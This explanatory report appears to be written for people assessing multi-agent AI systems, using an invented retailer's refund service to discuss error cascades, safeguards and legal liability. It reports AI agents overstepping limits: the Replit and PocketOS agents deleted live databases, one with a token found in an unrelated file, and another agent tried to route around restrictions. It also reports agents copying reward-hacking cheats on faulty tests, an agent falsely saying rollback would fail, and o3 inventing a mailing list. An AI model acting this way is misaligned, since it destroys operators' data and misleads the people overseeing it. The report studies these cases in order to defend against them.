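These results are probably close to a worst case. Developers train models to follow their instructions, so an agent is more likely to rely on a false notice in its instructions than on an odd remark in a customer's email. Xie and colleagues also chose β and δ to fit their own experiments, so the close fit doesn't show that the formula would predict the behaviour of another company's agents. For a real deployment, the formula is more useful for comparing two layouts than for forecasting the number of wrong refunds.

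### When agents agree on something false

Xie and colleagues call it a false consensus when the average probability of relying on a false claim rises above a set threshold and stays there for several rounds. Later corrections have more contaminated work to undo. When they intervened at the second step of a workflow, about one round of such work had built up, compared with almost four rounds at the sixth step.

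In 2025, a false claim spread among four agents in the AI Village, an experiment that gives AI agents their own computers and a group chat. The agents were organising a public event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment, all four then searched for the list for four days, although several people told them it had never existed. At one point o3 reported digital fingerprints of files that weren't there. AI Digest's timeline attributes the spread to the agents' memories.

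The only loss was four days of work. The error survived because the agents had saved the list in notes that they kept rereading, which could also happen with current models, even though they are much better than those of 2025. If one of the retailer's agents records that staff promised a customer a refund by phone, telling the agent that this is wrong may correct the error only in the current conversation, so someone has to correct the record as well.

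### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up forbidden methods from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway. In teams, each agent could read a record of the others' work, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

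Rejecting the cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected work cheated too. No honest solution passed the test, so the record still showed them a method that did. Open warnings reduced cheating more. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two. But a warning helped much less when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

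Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming, so nobody knows how often this would happen with refunds. It could happen if the policy agent learns from a record of earlier cases. Suppose the retailer requires a photo of the damage, and one agent pays a claim without it. If the record lists the claim as successfully closed, other copies may start to skip the photo. Starting each claim in a fresh session should help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time.

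Models differ a great deal in how often they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so a company should test the exact version it uses.

### What splitting the work among agents costs

The retailer could avoid some of these problems by using fewer agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work side by side without communicating, and of 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator that checks their work.

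These figures estimate how much extra computing work coordination failures caused, based on traces, the records of what the agents did and wrote during a task. They don't measure failure rates, so they don't show that uncoordinated teams make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. Uncoordinated teams failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents. Their mean success rate was 0.370, compared with 0.370 + 0.096 = 0.466 for single agents, which gives failure rates of 0.630 and 0.534. Teams with a central coordinator succeeded at a rate of 0.463, almost the same as a single agent.

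The agents in the uncoordinated teams also never read one another's work, so no error could spread between them. A final step joined their answers, including the wrong ones. In a statistical model that also included measures of coordination, such as efficiency and computing cost, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance. The 17.2 figure is therefore weak evidence about cascades.

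The type of task made more difference. Centrally coordinated teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents can study different sources at the same time. At planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The refund service is more like the planning tasks, because the policy agent can't start until the intake agent has found the order. The retailer should test whether one agent could do both jobs. This would reduce the steps from four to three, and if the combined agent were still right 99% of the time, wrong claims would fall from 79 to 59 a day. The retailer should keep the payment agent separate, so that the agent that approves a refund can't also send the money.

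### Structured handoffs

In a structured handoff, an agent fills in fixed fields instead of writing a free-form summary. The retailer's intake agent would pass on the order number, the delivery date in one agreed format, the customer's own words about the fault and the source of each entry. A program would reject incomplete forms.

Barrak found that structured handoffs helped some chains of agents a lot and others not at all. On programming questions, they raised one chain from 61% to 98% correct. Other chains gained nothing, usually because they were already almost perfect, and a few got slightly worse. On logic questions, the gains were small throughout. In the simpler chains, each agent passed on only the question and a one-letter answer, so part of the improvement may come from handing over more information. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model. The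 heavier ones took 20 to 25 seconds, compared with about two seconds for a light single-model setup, though this delay would matter little to a customer waiting for a refund.

A fixed form can still contain a wrong date, so the content needs checking too. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on confirmed claims and sends those that contradict them back to the agent. It labels uncertain claims and, in its stricter settings, checks them against outside evidence. In runs with planted errors, it kept the error out of the final result at least 89% of the time. More simply, the retailer could have a program take the delivery date directly from the order database, so that no agent has to pass it on.

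### Checking the result against the task

Evidence that a final check helps is mixed. Meiklejohn notes that, in the records Cemri and colleagues collected, systems with explicit verifiers had fewer failures, but those systems differed in other ways too. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams whose agents or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, but completed hardly any more of their tasks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that verifier agents often check only superficially. This fits the experiments in which reviewers failed to stop a planted error.

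The information a checker receives probably matters more than whether there is a checker at all. At the retailer, the checker should receive the customer's original message, the order record and the published terms, but not the earlier agents' summaries or the policy file. The table shows what difference this makes if the checker catches 80% of the errors it can see.

| Cause of the errors | Wrong claims a day | Left after a check against the policy file | Left after a check against the published terms |
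|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors by the four agents | 79 | 16 | 16 |
| Outdated policy file | 200 | 200 | 40 |

The 40 remaining refunds would still cost €2,400 a day, but the check would flag 160 claims a day for the same reason, which should lead someone to the file. The check has to come before the payment. *The Hallucination Snowball* also supports adding a check right after the first agent, where errors are easiest to detect.

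Ordinary software can do part of this work, such as checking that an order exists, that the purchase falls within the return window and that total refunds for an order don't exceed its price. This software can have bugs, but it doesn't share a language model's blind spots.

### Mixing models

A checker that uses the same model as the agents it checks is likely to accept their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself,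 because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

Buying a second model from another vendor therefore helps less than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting vendors may overstate how diverse a system is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. Forecasting errors probably exaggerate the problem, since any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when something surprising happens.

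Mixing models can still be worthwhile for checking. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), verifiers from different vendors judged AI agents' attempts to solve an open mathematical problem. In three of twelve cases, a Gemini model approved a false solution that a GPT model rejected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a majority vote among three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models gave less than half the improvement that would be expected if their errors were independent.

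For the retailer, two checks that each catch 80% of the errors would miss about 3 of the 79 wrong claims if they failed independently, and about 16 if they always failed on the same claims. If the "less than half" result held here too, at least 9 or 10 would remain. The managers can get a better estimate by running both models on old claims with known errors and counting how many errors both miss.

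There is less reason to mix models among the agents that do the work. In a small web research test by Kim, Gu and colleagues, mixed teams under a central coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams without a coordinator gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger member. Mixing models also doesn't help with the outdated policy file, because a second model that reads the old rule will approve the same refunds.

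## Limiting the damage an agent can do to live systems

Even a retailer that checks its agents well will miss some wrong decisions. The damage then depends on what the agent's account can reach and whether anyone can undo the result. The best-documented accidents involve coding agents, which write and run software and so often work close to the live systems that customers and staff use.

### Replit and the SaaStr database

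On 18 July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, posted that an AI agent had deleted his entire live database. He was using the agent, made by Replit, to build an application from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent had also disregarded an instruction to show him all proposed changes first, according to SFist (2025).

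The trigger is uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model generates explanations of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text, so this may not be the real cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin ignored this advice and recovered the data, manually according to Fortune (2025), or by running the rollback according to Vanlightly's blog post on cleaning up after AI errors.

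The freeze was only an instruction, and Replit's agent still had permission to change the live database while it worked on the development version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Over the following weekend, the company began to introduce automatic separation of development and live databases. It also improved rollback and added a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making any.

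### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how the company lost its live database on 24 April 2026.

Cursor, a widely used coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it came across a login that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do that it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway offered no way to restrict a token to certain operations, so this one could also delete storage.

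The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients no longer existed in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. It later said it had recovered the data, and it changed its system to delay deletions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups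 in 9 Seconds*.

Crane wrote in the middle of the crisis, after contacting lawyers, and he puts nearly all the blame on Cursor and Railway, although PocketOS had left the token in a file and had no recent backup anywhere else. Still, the change Railway made afterwards fits his account of how the deletion happened. Crane, in his project rules, and Cursor, in its own instructions, had both told the agent to avoid destructive commands, and Crane was paying for Anthropic's flagship model at the time, so neither strict wording nor a better model would have been a dependable safeguard.

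### Amazon

Amazon disputes most of what newspapers have written about its two cases. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, reportedly let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live environment, and Kiro deleted and recreated part of it. The interruption lasted about 13 hours, according to *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI accidents. It affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one region of mainland China.

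Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role (a badly chosen set of permissions) and argues that it could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company received no customer inquiries about it. In the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An employee quoted by The Decoder called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without intervening.

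Amazon and its critics mainly disagree about whether to call this an AI failure. An assessor doesn't need to settle that, because both sides describe an agent that made a destructive change with permissions nobody meant it to have. Amazon has since tightened permissions by requiring a second engineer's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times finding that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference disappeared before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an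 engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

By this account, the agent changed nothing itself, and the permission that mattered was the engineer's. The cause resembles the retailer's outdated policy file. Amazon also concedes that its systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Roytburg cites internal documents in which a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, afterwards promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, but Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools and mentions only updated guidance.

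People can also easily blame AI for outages it did not cause. In October 2025, an outage spread through AWS from its database service, DynamoDB. The published cause was a timing fault in ordinary automation. Hall (2026) warns in *AI code quality* that people who attribute every outage to a language model miss the mechanism that made the outage possible.

### The deleted television edit

The broadcaster TV4 confirmed that the finished second season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* was gone and that the backup had failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation blamed human error and found no AI involvement. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, relying on unnamed sources, had reported that the production company Mastiff "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent deleted the season.

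No public account explains what the agent's job was, which permissions it had or how long the deletion took, so the case is poor evidence about agents. It does show the value of backups, because a working one would have saved the edit whether an agent or a person deleted it. The raw footage survived, but several hundred people have to cut the season again. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027.

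### What the accidents have in common

At PocketOS, the agent met an obstacle, improvised a fix, used a credential with far too much power and took an action it couldn't undo. The same credential also gave access to the backups. The other cases share parts of this sequence. Kiro also seems to have solved a problem by deleting something, using overly broad permissions, but the engineers could rebuild the environment. At SaaStr, the agent could reach the live data, but a usable earlier state survived. The March outage at Amazon is similar only in that one mistake could affect too much.

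An agent can also do this kind of damage without a stray password. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clean up temporary files. A test correctly checked that the script would refuse to delete his home directory, but the step that cleaned up after the test then deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had no daily backup but recovered most of the 700 GB from other records.

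A month later, another developer told an agent to work only on copies of his files. The test copy contained 614 links that looked like folders but pointed to the live files. The agent followed them while emptying the copy and deleted 48,218 live files, as described in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The stored version history was also deleted, and there was no copy on another machine. In both cases the agent was using the developer's own account.

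At an AWS conference in December 2026, Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at the company, described a controlled experiment in which an agent also improvised, trying to get around restrictions to obtain a software package it needed to finish a job, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026). An assessor should therefore expect a blocked agent to try another way, and should ask which other ways exist.

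### What collections of cases can and can't tell an assessor

Several organisations keep records of such accidents, including the security vendor Cyera, which has 188 cases, and the AI Incident Database, which includes both Replit and Kiro. An assessor can use these records to decide what to test, since a kind of failure that has happened at several companies could plausibly happen at another.

The 188 recorded accidents don't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the runs that went well. If they happened in a million runs, the rate would be about one in 5,300. In a billion runs, it would be about one in 5.3 million. The number of accidents is also uncertain. Companies have reason to keep them quiet, and a deleted database is more likely to be reported than two hundred mistaken refunds. Some entries may not be agent failures at all. For example, someone who read nothing published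 after the day of the Aftonbladet report would have counted the television edit as one. Cyera also sells protection for company data, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

The collection could equally be growing because more companies use agents or because journalists have become more interested, so its growth doesn't show that agents are getting worse either.

### Narrow permissions that expire

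In Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*, Garman argues that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person it works for, and often far fewer. That upper limit alone would not have helped in AWS's December outage, because the engineer's permissions were already too broad. The retailer should start from what each agent's job requires when setting its permissions.

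The retailer can remove the records agent's permission to delete orders at almost no cost. The payment agent should have its own account, limited to €100 per claim, instead of using the finance department's.

The company still needs a way to pay refunds above €100. When the reviewer approves a refund of €240, the payment system can issue a token that is good for one payment of €240 to that customer and expires after ten minutes. If another agent finds the token in a file a week later, it will no longer work. This protects the company only if the program that issues tokens checks for the approval itself, because otherwise an agent could request a new token whenever the old one expired.

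Limiting permissions mostly takes staff time. Somebody has to find out what each agent needs, revise the list when the job changes, and deal with legitimate refunds that fail because a permission is missing. A failure in the token service can also stop all large refunds. A permission that is too narrow creates the kind of obstacle that started the trouble at PocketOS, so a refused payment should end the agent's work on that claim and send it to a person.

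When a supplier offers no way to narrow permissions, as Railway didn't, a company can put a gateway program between the agent and the supplier's system, or keep the credential away from agents altogether. Cloud companies now sell tools that give each agent its own identity, restrict its access and record its actions. Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout told Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that this becomes harder when a company's agents run on several clouds and platforms, and she doesn't think the industry has fully solved it.

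### Separate test and live systems

The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment and later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only that environment. Calling a system a test environment doesn't isolate it from the live one. The test system needs its own accounts and storage, and it should have no credentials that work on the live system. It also needs a check for links that lead out of it, like the 614 in the developer's test copy.

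For the retailer, this means a second order database and a payment system that sends no real money. The company has to pay for both and keep them similar to the live systems. It also can't simply copy real customer messages into the test system, because they contain personal data, and invented messages are usually tidier than real ones. Some errors will therefore appear only after the agents go live.

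### Delayed deletion and backups out of reach

With delayed deletion, a delete command hides the data at once, but the system removes it only after, say, seven days. This makes the deletion reversible during that time, provided that the agent's account can't shorten the delay and somebody is notified. The company pays for the extra storage and needs an exception for customers who have a legal right to prompt erasure.

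The retailer could likewise hold every refund for a day before paying it. If the outdated policy file costs €12,000 a day and someone notices after five days, the retailer can cancel the last day's payments and lose €48,000 instead of €60,000. But every honest customer would wait an extra day, all year round. The delay isn't worthwhile for €60 claims, though it might be for €6,000 claims.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's account can't delete it. The simplest arrangement is a separate account, ideally with another provider, that accepts new copies and blocks deletion of old ones for a fixed period. How often to copy depends on cost. The retailer could lose the records of up to 2,000 claims with a nightly backup, or about 83 with an hourly one if claims arrive evenly around the clock.

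Restoring a backup can cause a new error. If the retailer restores last night's order database, every refund that went out today looks unpaid, and the agents may pay it again. The payment system should therefore keep its own list of paid claims and refuse a second payment for any of them.

### What a limit of 50 refunds an hour does

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time, and a spending limit caps their total value. Both have to be enforced in the payment system, where the agent can't change them. For example, the retailer could allow 50 automatic refunds an hour, or 1,200 a day, and hold the rest for a person to review.

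Of the 2,000 claims a day, 1,700 are for €100 or less and need no approval. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that under the correct rules the service should pay 1,500 of these and refuse the other 200, which are the late returns of sale goods. With the outdated policy file it approves all 1,700. If the wrong refunds are spread evenly among the right ones, the limit has this effect:

| Per day | Correct policy file | Outdated policy file |
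|---|---|---|
| Refunds the agents approve | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| Paid automatically | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Paid although not owed | 0 | 141 |
| Held for a person | 300 | 500 |
| Held although owed | 300 | 441 |

The limit reduces the wrong payments from 200 a day to 141. At €60 each, the loss over five days falls from €60,000 to about €42,400. This assumes the person reviewing the held claims knows the published terms. If she works from the same file, she approves the other 59 wrong payments too, and the limit saves nothing. If nobody reviews the held claims and they wait for the next free hour, the queue grows by 500 claims a day.

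The limit also delays 300 legitimate refunds, or one in five, on an ordinary day. At one minute each and €28 an hour, checking them costs €140 a day, or about €51,000 a year. The limit saves about €17,600 each time the file is wrong for five days, so it pays for itself only if this happens about three times a year. This calculation leaves out the annoyance to more than 100,000 customers a year whose refunds arrive late.

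Raising the limit to 150 refunds an hour would let all legitimate claims through without delay on an ordinary day, but also all the wrong ones, because the error adds only 200 approvals to the usual 1,500. A limit on the total number of refunds affects legitimate and wrong claims alike, and it does nothing about wrong refusals.

Rate limits are much better at stopping a runaway agent. If a software fault makes the payment agent send one €100 refund a second, the retailer loses €360,000 an hour without a limit. A limit of 150 refunds an hour caps the loss at €15,000 an hour and has almost no effect on an ordinary day. The retailer should set the limit well above its normal peak, including the weeks after Christmas, and rely on other controls for the policy file.

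### Gradual release, automatic stops and rollback

In a gradual release, a company first applies a change to a small share of the work and extends it only if the results look normal. This suits mistakes that someone introduces, such as the new policy file with a return window of 14 days instead of 30. Suppose this file raises the share of refusals from 12% to 30%. If the retailer first applies it to 5% of claims, or 100 a day, about 18 customers a day get a wrong refusal, compared with 360 if it applies the file to all claims. Staff should easily spot 30 refusals among those 100 claims when they expected 12.

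Gradual release doesn't help when the error comes from failing to make a change, as with the outdated policy file, which is already in use everywhere. Running two versions side by side also means two customers with identical claims may get different answers, which customer service will have to explain.

An automatic stop is a program outside the agent that halts it when some measure crosses a threshold. It has to be automatic because people can't always react in time, and nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds at PocketOS. It also has to act before the damage is done. At PocketOS a single command deleted everything, so a stop based on the number of deletions would not have helped. Counting works better when the damage builds up. The agent that followed the 614 links removed about 55,500 files in just over 100 seconds, of which it was supposed to delete roughly 7,300. A stop after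 1,000 deletions would have blocked the legitimate job as well. A stop after 10,000 would have let the job finish and saved at least 38,000 of the live files.

The main drawback of an emergency stop is false alarms. If they halt the refund service once a month for two hours, about 170 claims wait each time, and staff may start to switch the agents back on without looking into the cause. A stop can also leave work half done. If it halts the payment agent but not the records agent, customers may get letters about refunds that were never sent, so the retailer has to stop the whole chain and list the claims that were in progress. Garman compares the emergency stop to a car's emergency brake, which is a last resort for drivers who rely mostly on the ordinary brakes and steering.

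Rollback suits systems that the company controls completely. The retailer can restore yesterday's policy file in seconds, but that doesn't recover refunds or withdraw letters. To correct those, staff need to know which claims the agents decided under the wrong file, so the company should record which version of the file applied to each decision. Rolling back the order database would also erase the correct entries that people and agents have made since. Staff should check the system rather than ask the agent whether a rollback is possible, because Lemkin could have lost his data by relying on the Replit agent's wrong answer.

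All these controls can fail without anyone noticing, as TV4's backup did. Van der Hout recommends independent tests when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agents and the security controls. The retailer could check its controls every three months in its test system. Staff would try a €101 payment without approval, trigger the automatic stop, delete the order database with the records agent's credentials and restore it from the backup. Guillemot's accident is a reason to run such tests on a machine that holds nothing the company needs.

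## Finding out who is liable for an agent's wrong decision

Even with narrow permissions and good backups, some wrong decisions will reach customers. Suppose a customer buys a €60 kettle from the invented retailer and sends it back unused after 20 days. The published terms allow this, but the policy file again has the wrong 14-day limit, and the retailer's agents refuse the refund by letter. She can bring several legal claims against the retailer, and must prove something different for each. The law varies by country, and the retailer sells mainly in the EU, with some customers in the United States.

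### Contracts and promises made by software

Her simplest claim is for breach of contract. She has to show that the terms promised a refund within 30 days and that she met them. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, or find out how the retailer reached its decision. The retailer can dispute the dates or the condition of the kettle, but it can't rely on an internal file that she never agreed to. If her claim holds, the retailer owes her the money whether an agent or a person refused the refund.

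The law is less clear when an agent promises more than the terms allow, for example by writing that she has 60 days. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which software can form a contract even if nobody at the company reviewed its actions. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided that the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. Neither law explains what happens when an agent goes beyond its instructions. The official comments on the model law treat software as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. But its drafters had programs with preset rules in mind and left software that acts autonomously to the courts.

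The model law also lets an individual undo some of her own mistakes if the company's software gave her no chance to correct them. The company has no matching right to undo its agent's mistakes, but it can argue that the customer must have known the offer was an error. In December 2023, a car dealer's chatbot in California "agreed" to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar after a user told it to agree to everything. The dealer didn't sell the car at that price, and the user would have had little chance of enforcing the deal in court.

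The best-known case about a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral on a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, but he had to apply before the flight. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), Air Canada argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, and that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him C$812.02, including fees.

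Moffatt won because the airline carelessly gave him false information and he reasonably relied on it, which is called negligent misrepresentation. The ruling didn't enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract, and it doesn't bind other courts.

### Negligence

In an ordinary negligence claim, the customer has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. For the kettle, a negligence claim is worse than the contract claim, partly because many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Negligence matters more when someone gets hurt, for example if a customer reports a scorched plug on a heater, an agent replies that this is normal, and she keeps using the heater until it starts a fire.

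The retailer could answer that it had tested the agent, that nobody could have foreseen such a reply, or that the customer should have unplugged the heater. But if its own records show that staff had already seen the agent dismiss other safety complaints, it could hardly call this reply unforeseeable. The customer's lawyer could also point to the Five Eyes agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The advice isn't binding, but a court may consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done. Her case would also be stronger if the retailer had broken a legal duty of human oversight.

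Courts have not settled whether to treat an agent like an employee. In common-law countries, an employer is usually liable for an employee's careless act at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Software isn't legally an employee, so a customer harmed by an agent's decision has to show that the company or its staff were careless, for example in choosing, setting up or monitoring the agent. This can make a claim about an agent harder to win than the same claim about a clerk.

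### Product liability and the EU's new directive

Under product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. Until now it has been unclear whether software counts as a product, and in the United States it remains unclear. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the design of its app.

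The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the old directive of 1985 continues to apply to earlier ones. The date of each model version is therefore legally important. If the retailer's vendor installs a substantially different model in January 2027, the new rules could apply to it, while the 2025 version would remain under the old ones.

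The manufacturer is mainly liable, and this includes any company that develops a product, sells it under its own name or makes it for its own use. The retailer could be the manufacturer of its refund service if its IT department built the four agents around a vendor's model. The vendor could also be liable if the model was a defective component. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available also counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU and, failing that, to a company that stores and ships the product. A distributor is liable if it doesn't name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

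Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the loss of data that the claimant didn't use for work. The customer with the burnt house can claim, and so could a customer whose private photos an agent deletes. The customer with the kettle can't, because a refused refund is a purely financial loss. Discrimination or a breach of privacy doesn't support a claim on its own either. PocketOS couldn't have claimed, because it is a company and lost business data.

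The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs.
- The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
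- If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may abolish that defence. If a software update under the company's control caused the defect, the company generally can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale.

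An agent's false statement will still be difficult to classify. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so someone who writes a bad recipe book isn't subject to product liability. The retailer could argue that the heater reply was only information, and the customer could answer that the agent that produced it was defective software. Courts haven't yet decided this under the new rules.

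Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. An assessor should check the list of national measures in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, for every country where the company sells. If a state misses the deadline, a customer there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

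The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people prove that a company was at fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A customer who sues for negligence therefore still depends on national rules of proof.

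### Discrimination

Suppose the policy agent refuses 12% of claims in fluent German but 20% of equally valid claims with mistakes typical of people who learned German as adults. Nobody at the retailer intended this, but EU law also forbids indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Once a customer has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer must prove that there was none, or that it had a legitimate aim and used appropriate and necessary means. The customer will struggle to show such facts, because only the retailer can compare the refusal rates.

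In the leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was turned down every time. He alleges that the software disadvantages applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday argued that the employers had made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because they had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. In May 2025 she also let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40 across the country.

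Both rulings are preliminary, and neither decides whether the software discriminated, but they show that a vendor can become a defendant alongside the companies that use its product. The theory depends on how much of the decision the employers had delegated, so it probably applies more readily to agents that make decisions than to software that only sorts documents.

### Consumer protection

The letter to the customer with the kettle misstates her rights, which may be a misleading commercial practice under EU law. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held in a case against the Hungarian telecoms company UPC that wrong information given to a single customer can be enough, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. The customer can also ask authorities or consumer associations to take up the matter, and they can act for all the affected customers at once.

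The retailer wrongly refuses 360 refunds a day, or 1,800 in five days. These refunds total €108,000, which the retailer owed anyway. Any penalties and legal costs would be extra.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought a case like this against the operator of a German beauty clinic's chatbot. In April 2025, the chatbot falsely told a visitor that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. After a warning from the association, the company switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction and a word filter to stop such answers. It refused, however, to sign a binding promise not to repeat them. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition, and to pay the association's €260 in warning costs.

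The association only had to show that the false statement could mislead people into a decision they would not otherwise have made. It didn't have to prove that a patient had lost money or that the company had been careless. The company said it had trained the chatbot only on its own texts, which contained no such error. The retailer's agents may therefore write false letters even if its policy file is correct. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

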